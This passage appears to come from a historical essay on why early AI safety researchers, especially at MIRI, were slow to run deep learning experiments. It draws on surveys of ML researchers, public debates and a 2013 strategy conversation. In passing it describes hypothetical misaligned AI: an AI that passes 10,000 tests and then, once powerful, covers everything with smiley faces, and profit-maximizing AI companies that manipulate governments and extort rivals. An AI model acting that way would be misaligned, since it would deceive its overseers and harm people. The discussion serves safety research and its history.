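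One critic replied that the core problems probably need people deliberately trying to solve them, and guessed that the safety community did about 70 percent of the valuable work. The critic also noted that Leech had found nine academic contributions over two decades, but thought that two contributions the safety community made in 2019 alone were more significant. Another critic compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because many academics study animals.

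Whoever is right about the value of this work, Leech's starting figure of tens of thousands of AI academics around 2020 makes a worldwide shortage of machine learning skills a poor explanation for the delay. There were fewer in 2014, but a field of 25 people needed only a handful of them. A better explanation would account for why so few joined or were asked.

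## What machine learning researchers thought of AI risk

Surveys from the time show that most machine learning researchers did not think AI risk was nonsense, so that is an unlikely explanation for why so few of them worked on it. In 2016 most respondents agreed that advanced AI posed a real problem, but most also thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in their field.

### Two surveys that reached senior researchers

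Computer scientists gave their views on AI risk long before deep learning. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

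Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, as deep learning was taking off. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked by what year such a machine would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of existing, and how likely it was to turn out well or badly for humanity in the long run.

| Group | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
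|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The bottom row is a poor guide to mainstream opinion, because two thirds of the answers came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most cited authors, who are a better guide, gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent and a merely bad outcome another 13 percent. Those averages don't suggest contempt for the idea, but a few very worried people can raise an average a lot, and 71 of the 100 authors never replied.

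Some people refused to take part because they despised the question. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the rest thought. They did not ask anyone about safety research.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, polled the fellows of the main American AI association in 2016. Eighty of the 193 (41 percent) replied. Etzioni asked when they expected superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said it would never happen.

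Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity". Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in the same magazine that the poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat. Russell, one of the most prominent people warning of the risk, had answered "more than 25 years". Only the quarter of respondents who said "never" clearly rejected the premise that superintelligence would arrive.

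### The 2016 survey of machine learning authors

The best evidence of what ordinary machine learning researchers thought comes from a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they invited 1,634 people who had published at the field's two leading conferences the year before, and 352 (21 percent) responded. Several of the survey's designers worked at FHI or AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, but the invitation did not mention the survey's topic.

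The survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2061. When the survey asked instead about machines that could do every job, the date moved to more than a century away, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. An American student who wanted to work on AI safety in 2016 could easily have had a supervisor who didn't expect high-level machine intelligence until around 2090.

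The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. The survey also quoted Russell's 2014 argument that a machine that maximizes a score will push anything the score leaves out to an extreme if doing so raises the score even slightly. If people care about something the score leaves out, the result may be a disaster, even though the machine did exactly what they asked.

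Only 11 percent said this was not a real problem, and another 19 percent said it was not an important one. The other 70 percent considered it at least moderately important. But 63 percent thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field, and only 8 percent thought it more valuable. About half wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and roughly one in nine wanted less.

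Between a tenth and a third of respondents were therefore dismissive, depending on the cutoff. The true share may have been higher among people with influence over careers. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents, who had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). They called these differences small and found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. They did not report whether either predicted answers to the safety questions.

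### How the answers changed

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
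| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers became much more favourable to safety research, while their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. Between 2016 and 2023, the share who called Russell's problem very important or one of the most important in the field rose from 39 to 54 percent, and the share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33 to 57 percent. Even in 2023, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

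In 2023, 55 percent of the researchers surveyed also said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher could evidently take the risk seriously and still think most discussion of it was uninformed.

Across these surveys, the median forecast first moved later, from mid-century in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2061 in 2016, partly because of the stricter definition. It barely changed over the next six years, then moved 13 years earlier after ChatGPT came out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates. The medians also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while people asked to give a probability for a given year put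 it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the results also depend on judgement calls in fitting and combining the answers.

Only 15 percent of those invited took the 2023 survey, so unconcerned researchers may have ignored it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method replies that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or something similar. That is a good answer to the charge that activists skewed the result, but it also means some estimates came from people who had barely considered the question and may have picked 5 percent as a polite way to say "unlikely".

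Surveys by other groups gave mixed results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning authors in which the median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at only 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36 percent found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

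Opinion has continued to change since. AI Impacts summed up its 2024 survey in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers surveyed wanted slower progress over the next five years and 39 percent wanted faster progress, but the question and the respondents were different.

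### What Ng, LeCun and Russell said

The most common view in the 2016 survey, that the problem was real but could wait, resembled what well-known sceptics said in public. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody can do useful work on overpopulation there until people have settled the planet, not that Mars could never become too crowded.

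Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, told The Verge in 2017 that machines' general intelligence was "not even close to a rat" and that many of the questions people were asking were therefore premature, though people should still think about them. He and Ng were both leaders in deep learning, so their dismissal did not come from scorn for neural networks.

In 2014, Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, had already answered the argument that advanced AI was too far off to worry about. They wrote in The Independent that if an alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would not simply wait for it to arrive. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell returned to Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people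 would breathe or eat there, since companies were spending billions to build general AI.

Ng's objection is strongest against research that requires a very capable system, and much weaker against research on failures that small networks could already show in 2015, such as an agent exploiting a flaw in its reward. Russell had similarly argued in 2014 that even fairly unintelligent machines would need the right values, and that giving them those values was as much a part of AI as containment is of nuclear fusion research.

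Andrew Ng's joke about Mars may put students off more than the careful argument behind it. But Ng's laboratory at Baidu employed Dario Amodei, who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at Google. In at least this case, working under a famous sceptic did not keep a worried researcher out of deep learning or safety.

### Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger's memoir, published in 2026, describes encountering such scepticism as a student. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, in one of the world's leading deep learning groups, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors. He was already worried about human extinction, and expected the experts either to have good reasons for calm or to look forward to AI replacing humanity, but he found that most of them had not thought about it.

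Krueger kept quiet at first. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI, and Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

Researchers began to argue openly about AI risk after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Krueger recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by the press coverage, and that Bengio blamed the fears on too much science fiction. Bengio sent the laboratory's mailing list a radio interview in which he played down the risk, along with an article critical of FLI's first open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers arguing about the risk for the next decade, and says that at first almost everyone he spoke to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

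Krueger is recalling this more than ten years later, after events have largely vindicated him, and he now campaigns on the issue. The email he reproduces from the time is better evidence, and it is more optimistic. In it he told the laboratory that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". Bengio also replied eleven times while running a busy laboratory, which suggests that he took the argument seriously enough to engage with it, even if he thought it was wrong.

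The memoir is also poor evidence of how many people left the subject because others dismissed it. Krueger stayed and became a professor, while someone who gave up in 2014 after a conversation like the one over drinks would be unlikely to write about it.

Bengio later changed his mind. He explained in 2023 that ChatGPT had made him expect human-level AI much sooner. That year he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated the statement. The Center introduced it by saying that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, so some stigma evidently remained.

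In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini describes a similar change. He went to an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2 as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks GPT-2 was harmless, but only because it was so incompetent, and he thinks the people who warned about later systems were right. Better AI systems seem to have done more to change both men's minds than better arguments did. If that was typical, safety researchers could not have won over many of their critics in 2014, however well they argued.

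### Whether weak arguments earned the dismissal

Some of the scepticism was reasonable, given what safety researchers and their popularisers said. A student who announces that AI will eat the earth asks listeners to accept a long chain of assumptions at once. Krueger himself was never quite convinced that a superintelligent system would necessarily want to take over. Most machine learning researchers read simplified versions of the arguments in the press, often illustrated with a killer robot.

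The 2016 survey asked machine learning researchers about two arguments for concern about AI. The first was that AI would improve itself so fast that it would soon leave humans far behind, in an "intelligence explosion". Half of the respondents thought this argument was probably wrong, and 29 percent thought it was probably right. The second was Russell's argument about badly specified goals, which 70 percent thought described at least a moderately important problem. This suggests that machine learning researchers were willing to accept a specific argument about a failure they could recognise.

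Russell, in his argument, described AI as a machine that maximizes a score, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom did. So that description did not necessarily put machine learning researchers off. Speculation about how fast AI would advance and whether it would take over probably did more harm to the subject's reputation.

The sceptics' arguments could be weak too. Krueger remembers Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. This does not address the worry about badly specified goals, though it is a fair reply to somebody who thinks that size alone determines intelligence.

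### How dismissal could have delayed experiments

Machine learning researchers' dismissal of AI risk could have slowed the turn to deep learning by keeping them out of AI safety, by leading supervisors to discourage students who wanted to enter the field, and by making safety researchers avoid an audience that laughed at them.

The surveys support the idea that most machine learning researchers stayed out because they saw better uses of their time. But the AI safety field was so small that it did not need most of them. About 8 percent of respondents thought Russell's problem more valuable than other problems. If the same share of all 1,634 invited authors agreed, that would be about 137 people, more than five times as many as worked in AI safety in 2015. That estimate is based on the answers of fewer than 30 people, and calling a problem valuable is much easier than leaving a good job to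 work on it. Still, the many applications for FLI's grants in 2015 show that some academics were willing to try safety work.

Evidence that supervisors discouraged students comes mainly from Krueger. He recalls that around 2020 he had the same conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference, with students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. He had seen professors say the same about deep learning in its early days. Such advice may have kept several recruits out of the field before 2016. But it was evidently still common after safety experiments were well under way at OpenAI and DeepMind, so it cannot have been enough to prevent those experiments.

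There is less evidence that safety researchers avoided machine learning conferences for fear of ridicule. The two groups had little contact before the meetings that began in 2015, but ridicule was not among the usual reasons that safety researchers gave Krueger in 2023 for still staying away. However, people may not like to admit that they fear ridicule, and there was less of it by 2023.

Machine learning researchers' dismissal of AI risk does not explain why people already paid to work on safety ran no experiments. MIRI's donors cared little what machine learning professors thought, and its staff did not need a supervisor's permission to train a network. Yet its research stayed mathematical even after it hired people with machine learning backgrounds. Working on theory did not protect MIRI from ridicule either, since machine learning researchers thought no better of its theorems than of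 its warnings. A working experiment would have been more likely to win their respect.

The order of events is also a problem for this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were running safety experiments by 2017, a year after 63 percent of machine learning authors had rated such work less valuable than other research. The large rise in support for safety research appears only in the 2022 survey. Nobody asked these questions before 2016, so opinion may already have improved between 2013 and 2016, and a small improvement among a few employers could have been enough for this work to begin. But safety researchers did not have to wait for most of the field to agree with them.

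## Doubts before 2019 that deep learning would lead to general AI

Safety researchers may have stayed away from neural networks because they doubted, as many experts did, that these would ever lead to general AI. By late 2026, systems based on deep learning had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. These successes don't by themselves show that the doubts were unreasonable, since people before 2019 could only argue from the evidence they had. On that evidence, a careful person could doubt that deep learning would be enough on its own, but had little reason to ignore it.

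### The case for doubt

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made one of the most detailed cases for doubt. His *Deep Learning* (2018) lists ten weaknesses of the method and traces many of them to one problem: networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on others.

In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place. Marcus argued that much larger networks still had this problem twenty years later.

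Recent experiments supported Marcus. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that A3C, the successor to DeepMind's first Atari player, failed at the game when they changed the paddle's height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 language models fell from 75 to 36 percent. Networks also needed thousands or millions of examples, whereas a person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can use the word at once. Marcus knew of nobody who had tried to use deep learning to teach common sense, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

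Some leading figures in deep learning had doubts too. Marcus quotes François Chollet, who wrote a popular neural network library, as saying in December 2017 that progress on vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three developers, had warned of inefficiencies in standard image networks that "may lead to their demise". A safety researcher could therefore know about deep learning and still doubt it. But the experiments tested only the networks of the day and did not measure whether such failures became rarer as networks grew, which is what a forecaster most needed to know.

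JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had reached similar conclusions a year earlier in a report for the Defense Department. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) calls deep learning revolutionary but finds "no present signs of any corresponding revolution" in general AI. JASON worried especially about reliability. One network correctly labeled a picture of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, but after a change too small for a person to notice, it labeled the picture a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Engineers could not predict where such errors would occur in a network with millions of weights.

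JASON also pointed out that AI had disappointed people before. By 1969 researchers knew that the simple networks of the time could not learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was switched on, and work on neural networks declined for about a decade. In the 1980s companies adopted expert systems, which apply if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Two thirds of the largest American companies reportedly used them by the end of the decade, but few further advances followed. These two failed booms are only a weak reason for caution, since deep learning was still improving quickly in 2017.

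In *performance trends in ai* (2017), the data scientist Sarah Constantin examined long-run trends and found that deep learning had brought a sudden jump in image and speech recognition but not in strategy games or language. The best program for recognising paraphrases did not use deep learning, and a chess program that did was only about as strong as ordinary ones from the late 1990s. AlphaGo's developers had to keep multiplying its hardware to get steady gains in playing strength. Constantin saw no empirical evidence that deep learning algorithms were "headed for general AI in the near future".

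Constantin had also written that image recognition was slowing down, but soon took this back. *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) explains the mistake. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains in percentage points must shrink near the top however good the method is. A better measure is the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises by the same amount every time the error halves. The ImageNet results show how much this matters:

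| Period | Top-5 error | Improvement per year, in percentage points | Improvement per year, in −log(error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011 | 28.2% to 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 2011 to 2012 | 25.8% to 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.45 |
| 2012 to 2015 | 16.4% to 3.57% | 4.3 | 0.51 |

Progress after AlexNet was less than half as fast as in AlexNet's year when measured in percentage points, but slightly faster on the logarithmic scale. Constantin now concluded that more computing power and data had been bringing constant returns, and that adding more should keep improving specialised systems for a while. Constantin still had doubts about general AI, having found no estimates of how quickly systems were improving at transferring skills between subjects.

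### The case for taking deep learning seriously

After AlexNet's success with images, deep learning soon worked in other areas too. JASON reports that Google's error rate for recognising single spoken words fell from 23 percent in 2013 to 8 percent in 2015. DeepMind's Atari player used the same design and settings for every game and beat human players at about half of them.

The Atari-playing system still had to learn each game from scratch. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Constantin quotes, described such progress as "general approaches for building narrow systems" and thought it was not much progress towards general systems. A safety researcher could agree and still expect the general approach to be part of whatever came next.

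AlphaGo's victory was harder to interpret. A 1997 New York Times article had predicted that a computer able to beat a human Go champion would show that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, JASON concluded that Go had not required general intelligence, since the program combined neural networks with search and reinforcement learning and involved no breakthrough in machine cognition. But the victory could equally suggest that experts had overestimated how much insight Go required, and might be doing the same with other hard tasks. JASON partly allowed for this. No machine could yet discuss whether a passer-by in a photograph would tip an accordion player, but JASON thought deep learning might manage it with a large enough data set.

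The growth of computing power was another reason to expect more from deep learning. In 2018, OpenAI calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, or about 18 doublings in five years. It warned against confidence that the trend would soon end, and thought that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start safety work right away.

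Shane Legg of DeepMind had long been more confident. In his early writings, he predicted human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because computers were getting faster and partly because he was enthusiastic about recent discoveries in neuroscience. Anyone could check the trend in computing power, but a careful reader had good reason to doubt that neuroscientists were about to explain how the brain works.

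### Christiano's argument for studying prosaic AGI

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who had co-written several papers on agent foundations, argued that safety researchers should probably focus mainly on "prosaic" general AI. He meant general AI that people could build without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, for example by training larger neural networks with existing methods. His argument did not depend on confidence that deep learning would lead to general AI.

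Prosaic AGI was a real possibility, and Christiano put the chance at more than 10 percent. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of how to think.

Second, nobody knew how to make such a system safe. Its developers would probably use reinforcement learning, which works best with a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit. Christiano imagined automated companies trained to maximize profit. They might sell better and cheaper widgets, but they might also manipulate governments and extort rivals. Their owners would have no ready way to make them pursue subtler goals.

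Third, researchers could start at once. They did not know exactly what future networks would look like, but Christiano argued that this did little to reduce the value of their work. Even if each possible kind of network needed a completely different safety method, researchers could work on the most likely kind. If that kind had probability p, they would have a chance p of working on the right one, so knowing in advance which kind would be built would make their work at most 1/p times as valuable. If p is 25 percent, that is a factor of four.

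Fourth, the work would probably be useful even if general AI did need new ideas, because its developers would still use many existing techniques.

Finally, the work would matter more if general AI arrived soon. There would be less time for new ideas, so the AI would more likely be prosaic, and there would be less time for safety research. Christiano guessed that an hour of such research was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

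The fourth step matters most to someone who thinks prosaic AGI is unlikely. Researchers will reject this step if they believe they could learn nothing about a superintelligence from a safety method for today's networks, and that belief is close to the framing explanation. The argument also gives researchers more reason to think about neural networks than to train them. Christiano himself said that the most appealing proposals for making AI safe still needed good ideas before anyone would know which experiments to run.

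Some people at MIRI thought nobody could make prosaic AGI safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this. If it was true, strong evidence for it would be valuable, since it might persuade AI developers to change course. In *What just happened?*, Ngo criticises both sides for treating theory as a way to build a different kind of AI from scratch, when it might also help make neural networks safe. Someone who held Ngo's view in 2016 could have expected deep learning to succeed and still worked on theory.

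### How few people expected scaling to be enough

Far fewer people believed that existing methods would lead to general AI mainly through more computing power and data. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei argued for this around 2018 in a long memo about what he called the "big blob of compute", but never released it. In a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team, Jan Leike argued for similar reasons that general AI was about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic. The 2016 survey showed that most machine learning researchers outside the laboratories also expected a long wait.

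Ngo is describing his colleagues' opinions from memory seven years later, and they may have objected more to Leike's date than to the idea behind it. Ngo's account of Amodei has some independent support. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 in late 2021, Yudkowsky called it some evidence for Amodei's view and credited him with something like an advance prediction. Yudkowsky had no obvious reason to flatter Amodei, whose view differed from his own. But an unpublished memo could not have changed many minds outside OpenAI.

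If Ngo's memory is right, it weakens the idea that doubt caused the delay. DeepMind's safety researchers had been training neural networks since 2017, although almost none of them thought that scaling alone would be enough. So safety researchers could see a point in experiments without believing in scaling.

### What Yudkowsky thought, and a withdrawn recollection

In 2025 a commenter on an online forum recalled an exchange with Yudkowsky in a Facebook group. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky said that deep learning would not lead to general AI and that symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and symbols, would. The commenter dated the exchange to about 2017 in one comment and to 2015 or 2016 in another. Another forum member replied that the story seemed made up. On 18 January 2026, after finding some of the old messages, the commenter added a note saying that they had misremembered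 important details and that readers should treat the account as unreliable.

The story was plausible, and it suited the commenter's argument that Yudkowsky had changed his mind without explaining why. A question archived on another forum contains almost the same memory, including the phrase "royal road". The same person could easily have written it, so it should not count as independent evidence.

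Yudkowsky's 2008 writing contradicts part of this explanation. He thought traditional symbolic AI would fall short of general intelligence however large the computer. He also criticized neural networks, but readers who know his early work say he objected mainly on safety grounds, because nobody could see how a network reached its answers and so nobody could trust it with great power. Someone could oppose building general AI from neural networks for that reason without predicting that other people would fail to build it.

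Yudkowsky underestimated deep learning. In a 2023 interview he said that he had not expected more layers of transformers, the networks behind modern language models, to lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had thought transformers would. His admission is more credible than a critic's recollection, although he made it long after the delay.

A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI said in 2025 that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never central to his argument, because any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to make safe. The colleague was defending the institute's founder, but if the claim is accurate, it counts against doubt about deep learning as the main explanation at MIRI and in favour of theoretical framing. Yudkowsky's theory would have made neural networks look unimportant whether or not he expected them to succeed.

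### Whether doubt justified so little work

Even the sceptics saw a role for deep learning. Marcus wanted to keep it as "one tool among many", and JASON expected it to become an essential part of more complicated systems. If they were right, general AI would still contain neural networks, and someone would have to make them safe. Many of the weaknesses they described were already safety problems. A safety researcher with a graphics card could study why a system mistakes a panda for a gibbon or fails because a paddle has moved.

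Even a strong sceptic had reason to put some effort into deep learning. In 2016, a sceptic might have given it a 10 percent chance of leading to general AI within 15 years, and otherwise expected general AI to arrive later by some other route. If early arrival makes research ten times as important, as Christiano guessed, the early case has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the later case 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so slightly more than half of the effort should go to the early case. If early arrival makes research only three times as important, the weights are 0.3 and 0.9, and the early case should get a quarter of the effort, or about six people in a field of about 25.

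A sceptic could dispute this calculation's assumptions that each case should get effort in proportion to its weight and that early research would be useful. In 2013 it was reasonable to expect the networks of the day to be obsolete long before general AI arrived. But even a small chance that this expectation was wrong would have justified asking one or two people to learn deep learning.

An organisation could specialise as long as the field as a whole had a mixed portfolio. By 2016 companies were funding safety research on neural networks, so MIRI could reasonably leave that work to them and focus on theory. That justification did not apply in 2014, when, by Farquhar's estimates, no one else was spending money on technical safety research.

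Doubt about deep learning is also a poor explanation for the lack of other experiments. JASON described several promising alternatives, including a program that learned to recognise a handwritten character from a single example by working out how a person might have drawn it. A researcher who thought neural networks were a dead end could have studied the safety of such systems, but MIRI's main results from those years were theorems.

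MIRI does not seem to have been especially sceptical either. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, suggested in 2013 that machine learning might be the easiest route to general AI. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk, called it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the day. MIRI's February 2017 newsletter did relay JASON's and Constantin's doubts, but it also reported AlphaGo's 60 straight wins against top professionals, and later that year MIRI moved its own forecasts for general AI earlier. By then its research had been mathematical for four years, so the doubts in the newsletter came too late to explain why it had started that way.

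## Reasons safety researchers gave for avoiding hands-on machine learning

Between 2013 and 2017, MIRI's leaders argued that a safe AI needed a design its builders understood, and that almost nobody else was working on one. They also worried about speeding up AI, but MIRI did not act on that worry until 2017, so it does not explain why MIRI chose mathematics in 2013. Its leaders rarely said that they lacked the means to work on neural networks.

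### The October 2013 conversation

In October 2013, a year after AlexNet's victory, Karnofsky called a meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept complaining to each other about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser came to defend it. Karnofsky was then at GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, so MIRI had good reason to mention anything it could not afford. Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

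Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he did not want MIRI to take it. He compared the problem to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a design that lets them guarantee how the system will behave, even if another design would need less effort. His choice of theory despite expecting machine learning to have the advantage is evidence that he was not motivated by doubt about deep learning.

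Yudkowsky wanted to create Friendly AI, his term for an AI that reliably acts on human values. He doubted that giving a few results to a project about to finish a dangerous system would help, because its builders would need to have worked with extreme care from the start. A careful designer might reuse parts of a system that others had built carelessly, but probably could not make the whole system safe.

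Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system in a Friendly AI if nobody could follow its inner workings. He imagined Google building one in 10 or 20 years that was about as good as human vision and used statistical methods like those of neural networks. Yudkowsky was basically happy to use it, provided the system only learned about the world and did not choose actions, though he doubted it would help much. He was afraid of learned systems that controlled how an AI rewrote itself. He said the machine learning of the day was fine, but he would worry much more about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

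Steinhardt had three disagreements with MIRI:

- He did not agree that AI researchers widely recognised self-reflection, the ability of a system to reason about itself, as an important problem.
- He was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.
- He doubted that builders had to design safety in from the ground up. With more technical research, they could add it later. Designing it in from the start needed less research but much more persuasion of other AI developers.

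They argued longest about whether testing could show that an AI was safe. Yudkowsky agreed that 1,000 draws from a barrel could predict the next draw from the same barrel, but he thought a superintelligence would be like a different barrel. He imagined an AI that can make people smile only by making them happy. It passes 10,000 tests, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers everything with smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that an AI with such a crude idea of happiness would never become powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would have misunderstood its goal.

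If Yudkowsky was right, experiments on weak systems could reveal little about strong ones. But he also said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because people found it easier to see how an AI reached its decisions. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate, and work on it could have begun in 2013. Other researchers were already examining what the units in image networks responded to, but nobody at the meeting proposed that MIRI do the same.

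A year after AlexNet, Yudkowsky, a founder of the main AI safety organisation, does not seem to have been following neural network research closely. He remarked that neural networks were still around but had "lost". Steinhardt, then a student, corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the older networks from deep belief networks, a newer kind that he thought people understood better, and Steinhardt replied that these were neural networks under a new name. The disagreement was therefore partly about words, but Yudkowsky had still needed Steinhardt to tell him how popular neural networks were.

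### Money, hardware and staff in the transcript

Nobody at the meeting complained about a lack of hardware. Computing power came up mostly in thought experiments, such as the moon-sized computer and problems that nobody could solve even with an infinite amount of it. Money came up in passing. Yudkowsky's strategy included finding enough to pay theorists, and Muehlhauser mentioned that MIRI was trying out grant applications. Karnofsky could influence donors, so MIRI had a reason to tell him if it needed more hardware. The lack of any such complaint is fairly good evidence that MIRI did not feel held back by a hardware shortage.

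Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that MIRI needed more people but disagreed about who they should be. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues in AI. He thought the problem was too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky trained himself, and that it needed a large academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find that more attractive if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unfriendly one first. He judged newcomers by whether they could find the flaws in a theory of Friendly AI, and MIRI was short of people who could. Nobody from MIRI said it was also short of people who could train a neural network.

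Muehlhauser also said he had moved MIRI from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013 because nobody else was doing the technical research, it attracted exceptionally clever people, academics took it more seriously, and other organisations had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work. None of these reasons depends on picturing AI as an ideal maximizer. But they are reasons to prefer technical research to strategy, and they would have supported experiments as well as theorems.

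Yudkowsky gave a more practical reason for working on the Löbian obstacle, one of MIRI's main topics. This is a problem in logic in which an agent that acts only on what it can prove has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same rules of proof. Yudkowsky said he could state the problem precisely enough for other people to work on it, which was true of very few problems in Friendly AI. He also said it might never arise in practice, although Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered it a real obstacle to safe AI. A small experiment would also have given newcomers a well-defined task, so the need for such tasks did not by itself favour mathematics.

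### What the participants assumed about AI

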